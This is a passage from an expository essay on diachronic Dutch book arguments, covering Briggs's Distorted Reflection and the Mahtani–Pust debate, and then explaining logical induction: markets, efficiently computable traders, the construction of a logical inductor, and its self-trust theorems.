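Few people are certain that they will always conditionalize on true evidence, and Qualified Reflection gives no advice to anyone with the slightest doubt. Briggs therefore defines a quantity, D_r, that measures how far the agent expects a later credence of r to be too high. Let each W combine one of the Bs with the claim that P1(A) = r. Then

D_r = Σ [r − P0(A | W)] × P0(W) / P0(P1(A) = r),

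where the sum covers all the Ws. The term in square brackets is the size of the error in one situation, judged by her present credences, and the rest of the formula weights it by how likely that situation is if her later credence is r. D_r is negative if she expects r to be too low. Distorted Reflection then requires that

P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r − D_r.

In Maher's example, which illustrates the correction, you are 90 percent certain that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so persuasive that you will become certain he knows, whatever he tells you. Reflection would require you to be certain of heads now on the supposition that you will be certain of it later.

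Suppose Persi is going to report either heads or tails, and you think these are equally likely. If he reports heads, there is a 0.9 chance that he knows and a 0.05 chance that he is guessing correctly, so your credence in heads given his report is 0.95. Then

D_1 = (1 − 0.95) × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.05,

and your credence in heads, on the supposition that you will become certain of it, should be 0.95.

Briggs also considers a version in which Persi speaks quickly when he is guessing and slowly when he knows. A slow report of heads, which has probability 0.45, deserves complete trust. A quick one, with probability 0.05, deserves none, but you will believe it anyway. Now

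D_1 = [(1 − 0.5) × 0.05 + (1 − 1) × 0.45] / 0.5 = 0.05,

so the answer is still 0.95. In the first version you were sure to make a small error, and in the second you have a small chance of making a large one.

Christensen's drug LSQ requires a much larger correction. Suppose first that no evidence you might get would justify a credence of 0.99 that you can fly, and that having this credence has no bearing on whether you can. Then D_0.99 is 0.99 − P0(F), and Distorted Reflection gives

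P0(F | P1(F) = 0.99) = 0.99 − [0.99 − P0(F)] = P0(F).

So you should simply ignore the prospect of becoming confident that you can fly.

Briggs's second version allows for a miracle. God might descend from the clouds and announce that you can fly, which would justify a credence of 0.99. Any other evidence would justify only 0.001. You will conditionalize in any case, but LSQ would make you believe that the announcement had happened even if it hadn't. Write M for the miracle and L for the claim that you take LSQ, and suppose that neither is evidence for or against the other. Then

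D_0.99 = 0.989 × P0(L and not M) / [P0(L and not M) + P0(M)].

Briggs's figures imply that the miracle has probability 0.001. If there is a one in twenty chance that someone has put LSQ in your coffee, D_0.99 is about 0.97. Your credence that you can fly, on the supposition that you will be 0.99 confident of it, should then be about 0.02. If the chance of being drugged were only one in 100,000, that credence should be about 0.98, because a miracle would be the more likely explanation for your confidence.

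An agent can also trust some of her possible later credences more than others. Suppose a hypothesis is hard to test. If her later credence in it is 0.45, she may well have reasoned sensibly, but if she becomes certain of it, she has more likely made a mistake. Her D_r could then be zero at 0.45 and large at 1.

It could also be zero because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Briggs thinks this is how Rational Joe obeys Reflection. But Joe satisfies van Fraassen's principle only if the errors cancel at each value of r separately. The patient who expected to overreact to her test result in both directions had a D_r of 0.1 at a later credence of 0.6 and −0.1 at a later credence of 0.2. Her errors balance overall, but she still violates Reflection, and van Fraassen's bookie can make money from her.

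Distorted Reflection sounds like a new rule about how much to trust oneself, but it adds nothing to the axioms of probability. The sum that defines D_r simplifies to r − P0(A | P1(A) = r). If we substitute this into the principle, we get

P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r − [r − P0(A | P1(A) = r)],

which is true of any numbers at all. In an earlier version of the argument, Briggs called it an "obvious theorem". Its value is like that of Bayes's theorem, which lets us calculate a probability that is hard to judge directly from others that are easier. It can't tell anyone how reliable Persi is. A person who thought that LSQ revealed the truth about human flight would satisfy it too, with a D_r of zero.

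### What the two dollars measure

D_r also explains the size of the bookie's profit, because van Fraassen's bets exploit the gap between r and P0(A | P1(A) = r). His profit per dollar is the absolute value of the error the agent expects at r, multiplied by how likely she thinks she is to reach r.

The agent in the rain example loses 5 cents on the dollar. Persi's friend would lose 2.5 cents to the same bookie, and the person with the suspicious coffee would lose about 5. An agent who is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence has a D_r of zero, and the bookie makes nothing from her.

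The $2 from the rain bets therefore measures how much the agent distrusts her later self, and that distrust may be well founded. Someone who fears that a stranger will drug her coffee ought to doubt her later credences, and the drugging would not be her fault. Briggs also allows that a person might choose future incoherence, for example by listening to Persi because he is usually right. She should then expect to be incoherent, so her self-doubt is accurate.

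Briggs supports the classification with a remark of Maher's. Someone who actually changes her beliefs in a way that violates Reflection, such as by taking LSQ, violates Conditionalization. Someone who violates only Reflection thinks that she *might* make such a change. The first person is like someone who believes a contradiction, and the second is like someone who fears that she does.

### An agent who knows her own mind

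In the suppositional test, the agent's evidence determines which worlds count. Mahtani's *Diachronic Dutch Books* (2012) shows that this causes problems if the agent learns something about her own credences.

Suppose the agent in the rain example will know tomorrow whether her credence is 0.5. This knowledge will be part of her evidence, so the test must hold it fixed, as it held the barometer fixed for the gardener. If her credence is 0.5, only the first two columns of the table count, and the three bets she has made lose $2 in both. If it isn't, only the last two count, and today's two bets lose $2 in both. Either way, the cells with the $18 gains no longer count, so the test now classifies her as incoherent.

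This amounts to an argument for Adapted Reflection, which is van Fraassen's principle restricted to agents who will know whether they have the later credence. But the restricted principle is no more plausible than the original. In an example that Mahtani adapts from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti tonight and suspect that you will later forget it. If you do forget, you will remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten, so your credence that you had it tonight will be 0.1. Even supposing that your credence will be 0.1, you are now confident that you are eating spaghetti. Briggs would call this harmless self-doubt. If someone will also offer you a bet on tonight's dinner, and you will discover your credence from your response, it is hard to see how that could make you incoherent.

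The addition is natural because a bookie who works out the agent's credence by offering her small bets may reveal it to her in the process. The test would then classify her as coherent if the bookie learns her credence secretly but incoherent if he does so openly, even though her doubts about her later self are the same.

Briggs accepted the verdict in correspondence with Mahtani. An agent who violates Adapted Reflection is either already incoherent or not a true conditionalizer. A true conditionalizer, for Briggs, is someone who knows for certain that she will conditionalize: "It's not good enough to end up having conditionalized by sheer luck".

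Mahtani replies with an example from chess. A spectator learns from a very reliable chess master that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. She knows the rules, so she could work out which player it is, but she can't be bothered and guesses correctly instead. We might call her irrational, but it is much less clear that she is incoherent. The charge of incoherence is weaker still if she quickly works through the moves and reaches the right answer without being quite certain of it. By Briggs's standard she still isn't a conditionalizer, because for all she knows, she failed to conditionalize.

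Briggs's answer also defeats most of the distinction's purpose, which was to separate people who fail to conditionalize from people who only suspect that they might fail to. Under the stricter standard, the suspicion alone makes someone incoherent. Mahtani concludes that the two diachronic Dutch book arguments either both succeed or both fail.

Rescorla finds this objection to the test convincing. He thinks the test leaves out the outcomes that matter most, those in which the agent is wrong about her own later credence.

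Counting every possible world, whatever the agent has learned, would not fix the test. As Mahtani later pointed out, it would clear people who violate Conditionalization of incoherence as well. The gardener's 50-cent gain would count, so her book would fail the test for the same reason as the rain bets.

### Bets on sentences stripped of their meaning

Three years after criticizing Briggs, Mahtani proposed a different way to separate the two books. Logicians often define a contradiction as a set of sentences that can't all be true however we interpret their non-logical words. Words like "all" and "not" keep their meanings, but "whale" could mean pencil. Mahtani applies the same idea to bets, so that an agent is incoherent only if she accepts bets that would lose her money under *every* such interpretation.

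Her bookie still has his spreadsheet of the agent's credences, but he can't tell what the entries are about. He can still exploit Alan, because one of the sentences is the negation of the other whatever "whales" and "mammals" mean. He can no longer be sure of exploiting Charlotte, who was unsure of her own credence that London is a capital city. As far as he knows, "credence" might mean "half-credence", where a credence of 0.6 is a half-credence of 0.3. On that reading, a half-credence of 0.75 would require an impossible credence of 1.5, so the ticket she sold for 80 cents pays nothing and she keeps the money.

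The book for Reflection fails in the same way. Mahtani's example is Delia, who has read that kebabs are healthy and has credence 0.7 that they are. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she will be drunk by ten o'clock and have credence 0.9, but this doesn't affect her present opinion of kebabs. Van Fraassen's bets cost her 4 cents. They work because the conditional bet comes into force exactly when the bookie later sells her a plain ticket on "kebabs are healthy". This is no longer guaranteed if the word "credence" might mean something else. Suppose Delia does reach 0.9, but the sentence "Delia's credence is 0.9" is false on the new reading. The bookie sells her the plain ticket, but the conditional bet is void. If "kebabs are healthy" is true on that reading, she gains 10 cents on the plain ticket and finishes 6 cents ahead.

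Mahtani argues that the book for Conditionalization isn't open to this objection, because none of its bets concern the agent's credences. Fred, the science student, bets only on his experimental result E and his hypothesis H. She thinks the bookie can be sure that Fred will lose, whatever "E" means.

Mahtani's argument seems to have a gap. The bookie sells Fred the last ticket if he sees that Fred has become certain of "E". If "E" could mean anything, Fred might be certain of a sentence that is false on the new reading. His conditional bet would then be void while the last ticket remained in force, which is what saved Delia. To close the gap, Mahtani would have to stipulate that whatever the agent becomes certain of stays true under every interpretation. Briggs needed a similar stipulation about possible worlds, and it caused the trouble with Adapted Reflection.

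Mahtani doesn't claim to have established the argument for Conditionalization, because she is still unsure what the bookie should be allowed to know. Someone who forgets what she ate a year ago may violate Conditionalization, yet she doesn't seem incoherent. Mahtani asks whether Lewis's bookie should know in advance what the agent's credences would be after learning E and perhaps forgetting other things, or only what they would be after learning E and forgetting nothing. A bookie with the first kind of information can exploit forgetful people, but one with only the second can enforce only an amended rule that allows for forgetting.

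In *Dutch Books and Logical Form* (2022), Joel Pust raises two objections that together put Mahtani in a dilemma. The first is that coherence depends on more than logical form. Suppose someone has credence 0.4 that Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, but only 0.2 that Ann is taller than Carol. She seems as incoherent as Alan. But a bookie who doesn't know what "taller than" means can't exploit her, because for all the bookie knows, it means "the mother of". The same goes for someone who isn't certain that nothing can be red and green all over.

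Mahtani could meet some cases of this kind by taking a broader view of logic. There are logics of necessity, obligation, knowledge and credence, and of words like "I" and "now". Pust's second objection is that a logic broad enough to include these would restore the books that Mahtani wants to block. The bookie would see that Charlotte has credence 0.75 in some sentence, and credence 0.8 in "my credence now in that sentence is 0.75". Even without knowing that the sentence was about London, he could see that buying the second ticket from her would make him a 20-cent profit. The same reasoning would restore the book for Reflection.

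Pust is also less sure than Mahtani that Charlotte is blameless. Mahtani compared ignorance of one's own credences to ignorance of one's blood group, but we can't discover our blood group by introspection, and we don't assess blood groups for rationality. Pust concludes that we still have no way to accept the Dutch book for Conditionalization while rejecting the one for Reflection.

Rescorla agrees with Mahtani that van Fraassen's bets don't guarantee a loss, but rejects her reason because people bet on what a sentence means. If "Delia's credence is 0.9" had meant something else, a bet on it would have been a different bet. We can't find out whether a ticket on rain is bound to lose by asking what it would pay if "rain" meant snow. This objection seems right, and it counts against Mahtani's proposal even if she can answer Pust. Rescorla instead looks for the missing outcomes in the agent's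 possible mistakes about herself. Van Fraassen (2023) comments in *Reflection and conditionalization* that this approach relies on a weakened concept of sure loss.

Qualified Reflection doesn't depend on how this dispute turns out, since its proof uses no bets and no suppositional test, but it is limited by the kind of agent it describes. Mahtani's chess spectator has all the evidence she needs, and the rules of chess settle which player can force mate, but she doesn't have the result of the calculation. The axioms assume she does, because they require her to give credence 1 to everything that follows logically from what she is certain of. Distorted Reflection can't help her correct for her doubts either, because to work out D_r she would have to know P0(A | W) for every situation W, which in her case means already knowing who wins.

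## The polynomial-time trader and what it knows

Mahtani's chess spectator is uncertain about something that the rules of chess already settle. Calculation alone can resolve such *logical uncertainty*, whereas finding out how a coin landed requires looking. For someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π, a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7 seems sensible, yet the axioms of probability forbid it. If the digit is a 7, they require her to be at least as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

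Arithmetic determines every digit of π, but no computer will ever reach some of them. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), two companies ran a server for nearly 110 days to compute π to 314 trillion digits. The digit in position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function, is already out of reach at n = 4. The positions for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 7 and 61, but the position for n = 4 is a number too long to write out.

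Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that only someone who knows all of logic and mathematics is safe from a bookie who may have proofs that she lacks. He and Ian Hacking wanted a weaker test that a limited reasoner could pass. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed one. They limit how fast the exploiter can compute, let it bet forever, and ask whether its winnings can grow without bound.

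### Prices, proofs and orders

A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The list for day n, written Pn, gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1. The price Pn(φ) is the reasoner's credence in the sentence φ that day. She will buy or sell a $1 ticket on φ, here called a share, at that price. P0 and P1 are now entries in an infinite sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence, in which the reasoner fills in one column a day. The daily columns separate what she already believes from what she could work out. For example, most people know at a glance that 1 + 1 is even, but they would have to count the ones in a much longer sum to know that it is even.

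The proofs come from a *deductive process*, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D1, D2 and so on, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dn contains every theorem that Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) can prove in at most n characters. One can also think of the process as a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The reasoner wants her prices to be good before the proofs arrive.

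The exploiter is a *trader*, which is a sequence of orders, one for each day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, describes traders as "computable bookies". An *order* states how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at the day's prices. If φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30, an order to buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ costs 3 × 40 − 2 × 30 = 60 cents. At those prices the shares are worth exactly what the trader pays, so each bet is fair by the reasoner's credences when she makes it, as in any diachronic Dutch book.

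The quantities in an order can depend on the prices. In place of a number, the order may contain an *expressible feature*, a formula that yields a number once the prices are filled in. Its ingredients are fractions and the prices of any sentences on any days up to and including the present one. It may add them, multiply them, take the larger of two, or divide 1 by a quantity that never falls below 1. For example, the formula

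max(0, P6(φ) − P7(ψ))

in an order for day 7 requests 0.3 shares if φ cost 50 cents on day 6 and ψ costs 20 cents on day 7. Another order might compare the prices of φ and "not not φ", buy the cheaper and sell the dearer. This works whatever φ is about.

A trader is *efficiently computable* (e.c.) if some program, given n, writes out the trader's order for day n within a number of steps set by a fixed polynomial in n, such as 5n³ + 10. The order contains formulas that depend on prices, but the program doesn't have to compute those prices. The time limit grows each day, but far more slowly than an exponential would. Polynomial time is a convenient choice of limit. A market that only had to withstand linear-time traders could run faster, but it would miss more patterns.

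### When a trader exploits a market

The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true. A *world* is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all the sentences. It is still open on day n if it makes every sentence in Dn true and treats "not", "and" and "or" correctly. An open world needn't be mathematically possible. For example, a world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 3 and a 7 stays open until the deductive process produces sentences that exclude it. Rescorla thought that a loss is sure only if the agent can see no way of avoiding it. Open worlds make a similar idea precise. For any finite list of sentences, a computer can check which combinations of truth values remain open.

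Now add up the trader's cash and shares on every day n, in every world that is open on that day. The trader *exploits* the market if these totals have a lower limit but no upper limit. In symbols, write W(T1 + … + Tn) for the value in world W of everything the trader has bought and sold by day n. Exploitation means that the set

{W(T1 + … + Tn) : n ≥ 1 and W is open on day n}

is bounded below and unbounded above. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a deductive process, if no e.c. trader exploits it. Such a market is a *logical inductor*.

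Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader is $4.50 ahead in some open worlds on day 9 and $4.50 behind in others. On day 10 the worlds in which the sentence is false drop out, and the trader is $5 ahead in all that remain. By day 100 it is $50 ahead. It exploits the market because it never risked more than $4.50 and its gains grow without limit.

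A trader can make steady profits and still fail to exploit the market. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, and φ's price swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. Two traders buy at 40 and sell at 60. One trades ten times as many shares in each round as in the last, while the other always trades a single share. The table shows each trader's total in the worst open world while it holds the shares, and its total after it sells them.

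| | Growing trader, holding | Growing trader, after selling | One-share trader, holding | One-share trader, after selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (10 shares or 1) | −$4 | +$2 | −$0.40 | +$0.20 |
| Round 2 (100 shares or 1) | −$38 | +$22 | −$0.20 | +$0.40 |
| Round 3 (1,000 shares or 1) | −$378 | +$222 | $0 | +$0.60 |

The growing trader makes money in every round but doesn't exploit the market, because its possible losses have no limit. The one-share trader is an exploiter and makes 20 cents a round. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader like this to prove that the price of every sentence converges in a logical inductor. With these numbers, their version buys up to a full share at 40 cents or less, nothing at 45 cents, and a proportionate fraction in between. To track its holdings, it copies the formulas for all its earlier orders into each new one. The order gets longer every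 day, but only in proportion to n, so the trader is efficiently computable.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" has a proof, in every open world at least one set of shares is worth $10, even if the axioms decide neither φ nor ψ. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader gains at least $5 each time it makes this purchase.

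A trader's gains need not be certain for it to exploit a market. Suppose that a sentence which the axioms neither prove nor refute costs 50 cents on day 1 and that its price halves every day after that. A trader that buys one share a day spends less than $1 in total. The axioms never rule out the worlds where the sentence is true, and in those worlds the trader's holdings grow by almost $1 a day. The trader therefore exploits the market, although it may never collect any money. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, summarizes the criterion by saying that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. "Profit" has to include merely possible profit of this kind. For this reason, the price of an undecided sentence can't converge to 0 or 1 in a logical inductor.

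### What the trader has on day n

When it comes to place its order for day n, an e.c. trader can draw on the following:

- the number n, and whatever its program can compute from n in polynomial time;
- any finite stock of facts that its programmer wrote into it;
- the price of any sentence on any day up to and including day n, as an ingredient of an expressible feature.

The trader doesn't see later prices, so it can't act as Christensen's prescient bookie unless it can compute tomorrow's price in time. It also isn't told how the reasoner updates, which Lewis's bookie needs to know. A programmer could include the market's source code in the trader, but running that code may take far longer than the trader has. Like van Fraassen's bookie, though, the trader can wait until a later day and base its order on the credence it finds then. It doesn't have to infer that credence from behaviour, because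 the prices are public.

The trader also has no direct access to the deductive process. It must check whether a proof has appeared within its own time limit, which may be too short to compute Dn on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore have the trader spend a little longer each day checking whether an earlier investment is now safe, until it eventually gets the answer. Until then, it scales down its new orders so that its open bets stay within a budget. The delay may be enormous, but it doesn't prevent exploitation, which has no deadline.

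The second item on the list brings back Eells's problem only in a limited form. A programmer who knows that φ is a theorem can write a trader that buys a share of φ every day, which makes money whenever the price is below $1. Once the proof appears, the trader's total profit is the sum of 1 − Pn(φ) over all the days so far. In a logical inductor this sum must stay bounded, or the trader would exploit the market. So a bookie who knows one more logical fact than the reasoner can win something from her without her violating the criterion, but he can't win for ever unless she keeps ignoring the proof.

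To make unlimited profits from infinitely many different facts, a trader must be able to compute something about them. On day n, it has time to compute the nth digit of π, because known methods take a number of steps polynomial in n. It could therefore profit without limit from a market that priced "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 10 cents on every day n. The trader can also quickly write down the same sentence about the Ack(n, n)th digit, but it can't find out whether that sentence is true.

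For these digits, Garrabrant and colleagues recover the credence that seemed sensible at the start. Suppose that one in ten of the sentences is true in the long run, and that no e.c. method of selecting sentences, even one that uses the market's prices, picks true ones more or less often than that. Then a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell a share, wait until the deductive process settled it, and then sell another. It would pay out $1 about one time in ten and gain 5 cents a share on average. The 10-cent price is thus relative to what polynomial-time programs can detect, and someone who could calculate the digits would find it wrong every time.

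Prices have to reflect any pattern traders can find, even if the proofs take too long to produce. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each n, one can prove that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2 by running the program, which might take millions of years. The nth sentence, which states this result for input n, is easy to write down. If the price of the nth sentence on day n kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents' profit and start again. So the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

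### The sentence "my price is below 50 cents"

Expressible features must be continuous, a restriction unrelated to computing time. A tiny change in a price can therefore make only a tiny change in an order. A trader cannot, for example, place the order "Buy one share if the price is below 50 cents, otherwise sell one", because the quantity jumps at 50 cents.

Traders can't have such jumping orders, because no market could then satisfy the criterion. Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves gives a sentence χ of arithmetic that is true exactly if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If the market sets the price at 49 cents, χ is true, and the trader with the jumping order buys a share worth $1 for 49 cents. If the market sets it at 50 cents, χ is false, and the trader sells a worthless share for 50 cents. The trader gains at least 50 cents whatever the price.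 There is one such sentence for every day, and the deductive process eventually settles each of them, because the price is the result of a computation. By keeping only one bet open at a time, the trader could limit its risk and win forever.

Suppose the order changes continuously with the price instead of jumping. For example, the trader could order 100 × (0.5 − Pn(χ)) shares, where a negative number means a sale. It then buys one share at 49 cents, sells one at 51, and does nothing at 50. More generally, any continuous order that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between, and the market can set that price.

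Garrabrant and colleagues read the condition as a limit on precision. On any given day, price changes within some small margin barely affect the trader's order. The margin may shrink from day to day, but it never reaches zero. By definition, then, the traders share the imprecision that Rescorla found in people's knowledge of credences, although they are never mistaken about a credence by more than their margin.

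With this limit in place, the paradoxical sentences cause no harm. A logical inductor's price for χ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. If the sentences mention 80 cents instead, the price approaches 80 cents. It gets too close for any e.c. trader to profit from guessing which side it will fall on, and the proportion of the sentences that turn out true keeps returning to about 80 percent. After day n, anyone who computes the exact price can see whether the sentence was true, and the price then moves towards $1 or $0.

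Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who owns a very precise brain scanner. She asks you how likely it is that at ten o'clock tomorrow you will have credence below 0.8 in this same claim. If you become confident that you will, your credence is above 0.8 and the claim is false, but if you become confident that you won't, your credence is below 0.8 and the claim is true. Both cases push your credence towards 0.8, until you can't tell whether the scanner will show it to be below 0.8.

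### Building a market that no trader exploits

The criterion is useful only if some market can satisfy it, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable market that does. Their construction combines all the e.c. traders into one trader, then sets prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

First, the algorithm needs a list of the traders. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n it runs each program for the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program has written a legitimate order by then, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise that trader does nothing for the day. Every e.c. trader appears on the list. The kth trader starts on day k, so the algorithm runs only finitely many traders on any day.

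Second, the algorithm makes a copy of each trader for every whole number b and gives that copy a budget of b dollars. It scales down the copy's orders whenever they might cost more than b dollars in some open world, and stops the copy if it might already have lost that much. A copy of the growing trader with a budget of $50 could complete its first two rounds, but it couldn't buy a thousand shares in the third. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly as the original would.

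Third, the algorithm adds up the orders of all the copies, giving a weight of 2^(−k−b) to the copy of trader k with budget b. Over all time, this combined trader can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over every k and b, which is $2. If any trader on the list exploited the market, the combined trader would get a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on the other copies, so it would exploit the market too.

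The last step is to find prices that the combined trader can't exploit. Consider a rule that adjusts any list of prices for the sentences in the trader's order. It raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, stopping at 1 or 0. This rule is continuous because the orders are, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher, 2017) describes these as the trader's own fair prices. For an order of 10 × (0.3 − price) shares, the fixed point is 30 cents, where the trader does nothing. For an order to buy one share at any price, it is $1. At any fixed point, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, and it can't gain from either.

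The exact fixed point may not be a list of fractions, so the algorithm searches lists of fractions until it finds one at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The combined trader's total gain therefore never exceeds $1. This means it doesn't exploit the market, and so no e.c. trader does.

The reasoner knows much more about her exploiters than they know about her. She reads their orders for the day before she sets her prices, whereas the bookies facing Alan and the gardener saw their credences before choosing the bets. She also computes for far longer than any trader on the list. Zollman and Dorst wanted the bookie to share the agent's limits. The e.c. traders have tighter limits than the reasoner, so if one of them did exploit her, the reason would not be that it could compute faster.

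### An unlimited loss in place of a sure one

A classical Dutch book needs only one set of bets. Alan loses 10 cents for certain on his two whale tickets, which is enough to show that his prices are incoherent. A market could set the same two prices on a single day and still be a logical inductor. A trader could make a large sure profit that day by trading many shares, but the profit would still be finite. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, in any way, leaves it a logical inductor. Only mistakes that keep recurring, and that some e.c. trader can keep finding, violate the criterion.

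In the classical argument, the size of the loss didn't matter because the bookie could always raise the stakes. In logical induction, a trader's gains have to grow without limit through its own sequence of orders. In return, the trader doesn't need a guaranteed profit, and it can keep losing in some worlds forever as long as its losses are bounded.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which tests the coherence of language models' answers, also considers bookies with limited powers but still requires a guaranteed profit from a single set of bets. It measures incoherence by the largest profit a trader can guarantee by buying or selling at most one share in total. By this measure Alan's incoherence is 5 cents, which the trader gets by selling him half a ticket on each claim. A score like this can assess one set of credences at one time, which the logical induction criterion can't do.

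This difference bears on Christensen's complaint that diachronic books pit one set of beliefs against another. No single day's prices can violate the logical induction criterion, so the exploitation of a market counts against the reasoner's method of producing prices, not against her beliefs on any particular day. Skyrms's defence of Lewis's bets was similar, but it worked only for agents who have an update rule. A market has one by definition, since it is a computable sequence.

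The drawback of this tolerance is that the criterion requires nothing by any particular date. For every theorem, a logical inductor's price eventually stays above 99 cents, but Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable function gives how long this takes for each theorem. If one did, a program could use it to decide which sentences have proofs, which is impossible. A person could bet for forty years with absurd credences throughout, and those credences could still be the start of a sequence that satisfies the criterion. The criterion is therefore a much weaker standard for people than Lewis's, though a reasoner can meet it without knowing all of mathematics. It is still strong enough for traders that buy on one day and sell on a later one to enforce a version of trust in one's future credences.

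## Self-trust theorems from traders who buy now and sell later

In their shorter account of logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve conditions that a good reasoner about mathematics should meet. One is self-trust, which means that she should expect her later beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than her present ones. The group designed the logical induction criterion to secure only two of the conditions, that a computer can work out her credences and that nobody can run a Dutch book against her in practice. The other ten, including self-trust, follow as theorems.

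If an agent is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence, the axioms of probability imply that she trusts her later credences. That argument doesn't apply to a logical inductor, because its prices on any given day may violate the axioms, and they change with longer calculation as well as with new proofs. Its present prices stay in line with its later ones because a trader could otherwise keep profiting forever by buying on one day and selling on another.

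### A contract that pays a later price

Suppose a share of φ costs 60 cents on day n. The market also prices sentences about its own later prices, since prices are computed and arithmetic can describe computations. A trader can therefore buy or sell a contract that pays whatever φ costs on some later day.

The contract is a bundle of ordinary shares. On day 10, it contains a tenth of a share in each of ten sentences: "φ's later price is above 0", "φ's later price is above 0.1", and so on up to 0.9. If the later price is 65 cents, seven of these sentences are true and the contract pays 70 cents. On day n the bundle has n parts, so it overpays by less than 1/n dollars, which soon becomes negligible.

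The cost of the bundle is the reasoner's *expected* later price. For any quantity X between 0 and 1 that a formula defines uniquely, Garrabrant and colleagues define her expectation on day n as

En(X) = [Pn("X > 0") + Pn("X > 1/n") + … + Pn("X > (n−1)/n")] / n.

A reasoner's expectation could exceed 1 if we computed it in the seemingly more natural way, by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and weighting each one by the price of "X lies in this interval". She might give several intervals a high price before she works out that X has only one value.

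Now suppose φ costs 60 cents but the contract on its later price costs 70. The trader buys a share of φ and sells a contract. On the later day, it sells the share at that day's price, which is also what it owes on the contract.

| | Later price 20 cents | Later price 90 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of φ, bought on day n | −$0.60 | −$0.60 |
| Contract, sold on day n | +$0.70 | +$0.70 |
| Share of φ, sold on the later day | +$0.20 | +$0.90 |
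| Payment on the contract | −$0.20 | −$0.90 |
| Total for the trader | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

Apart from rounding, the trader gains 10 cents whatever the later price is. If the contract cost less than φ, the trader would sell the share and buy the contract instead. Because the contract protects against price movements in either direction, the trader only has to look at the later price on the day, whereas Christensen's prescient bookie had to know in advance whether the agent's credence would rise or fall.

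A reasoner can change her mind for good reasons without losing money to this trader. She loses only if her present price differs from the average of the prices she expects to post later. Zollman and Dorst's agent will notice if a fair coin lands heads but not if it lands tails. Her credence in heads is 0.5, but she expects her later credence to average 0.75. If she posted her prices like a market, the trader would buy heads for 50 cents, sell the contract for 75, and make 25 cents however the coin landed.

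### The later day

The trader has to recognise the later day when it arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore choose it with a *deferral function*, a rule f that gives a later day f(n) for each day n. It must satisfy two conditions:

- f(n) is greater than n;
- a program can compute f(n) in a number of steps polynomial in f(n).

The rules n + 1, 2n and 2^n all qualify. The time limit depends on f(n) rather than n because the trader can buy without knowing when it will sell, as long as it can work out on day f(n) that this is the day to sell. If f(n) were instead n + 1 when the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is even and n + 2 when it is odd, the selling day would be at most two days away, but the trader couldn't tell which day it was unless there is some shortcut to the digit.

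We can now state the first theorem, *No Expected Net Update*. Let φ1, φ2, … be a sequence of sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time, and let f be a deferral function. Then in any logical inductor

Pn(φn) ≈ En(Pf(n)(φn)),

where ≈ means that the difference between the two sides approaches zero as n grows. (Pf(n) is the price list for day f(n).) If the two sides differed by at least 5 cents on infinitely many days, the trader could repeat its deal without end.

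So if the reasoner knows in advance what price she will give φn on day f(n), she learns to give it roughly that price by day n. Weiss's presentation of Reflection also begins with this special case, using a gambler who is certain what her later probability will be.

No Expected Net Update is a special case of *Expected Future Expectations*, which covers any quantities X1, X2, … between 0 and 1 whose definitions a program can write down in polynomial time:

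En(Xn) ≈ En(Ef(n)(Xn)).

For example, Xn might be the output of a slow program that always returns a number between 0 and 1. The reasoner may have no idea what the output is, but she can't keep expecting a low number today while expecting to expect a high one tomorrow. If Xn is 1 when φn is true and 0 when it is false, this result reduces to No Expected Net Update.

Both theorems are approximate versions of the averaging condition, the weaker of the two conditions introduced at the start. They don't rule out the patient who thinks she will overreact to her test result in both directions. Her errors cancel out on average, so a trader who deals only in φ and the contract on its later price can't make money from her.

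### Waiting for the contract to pay

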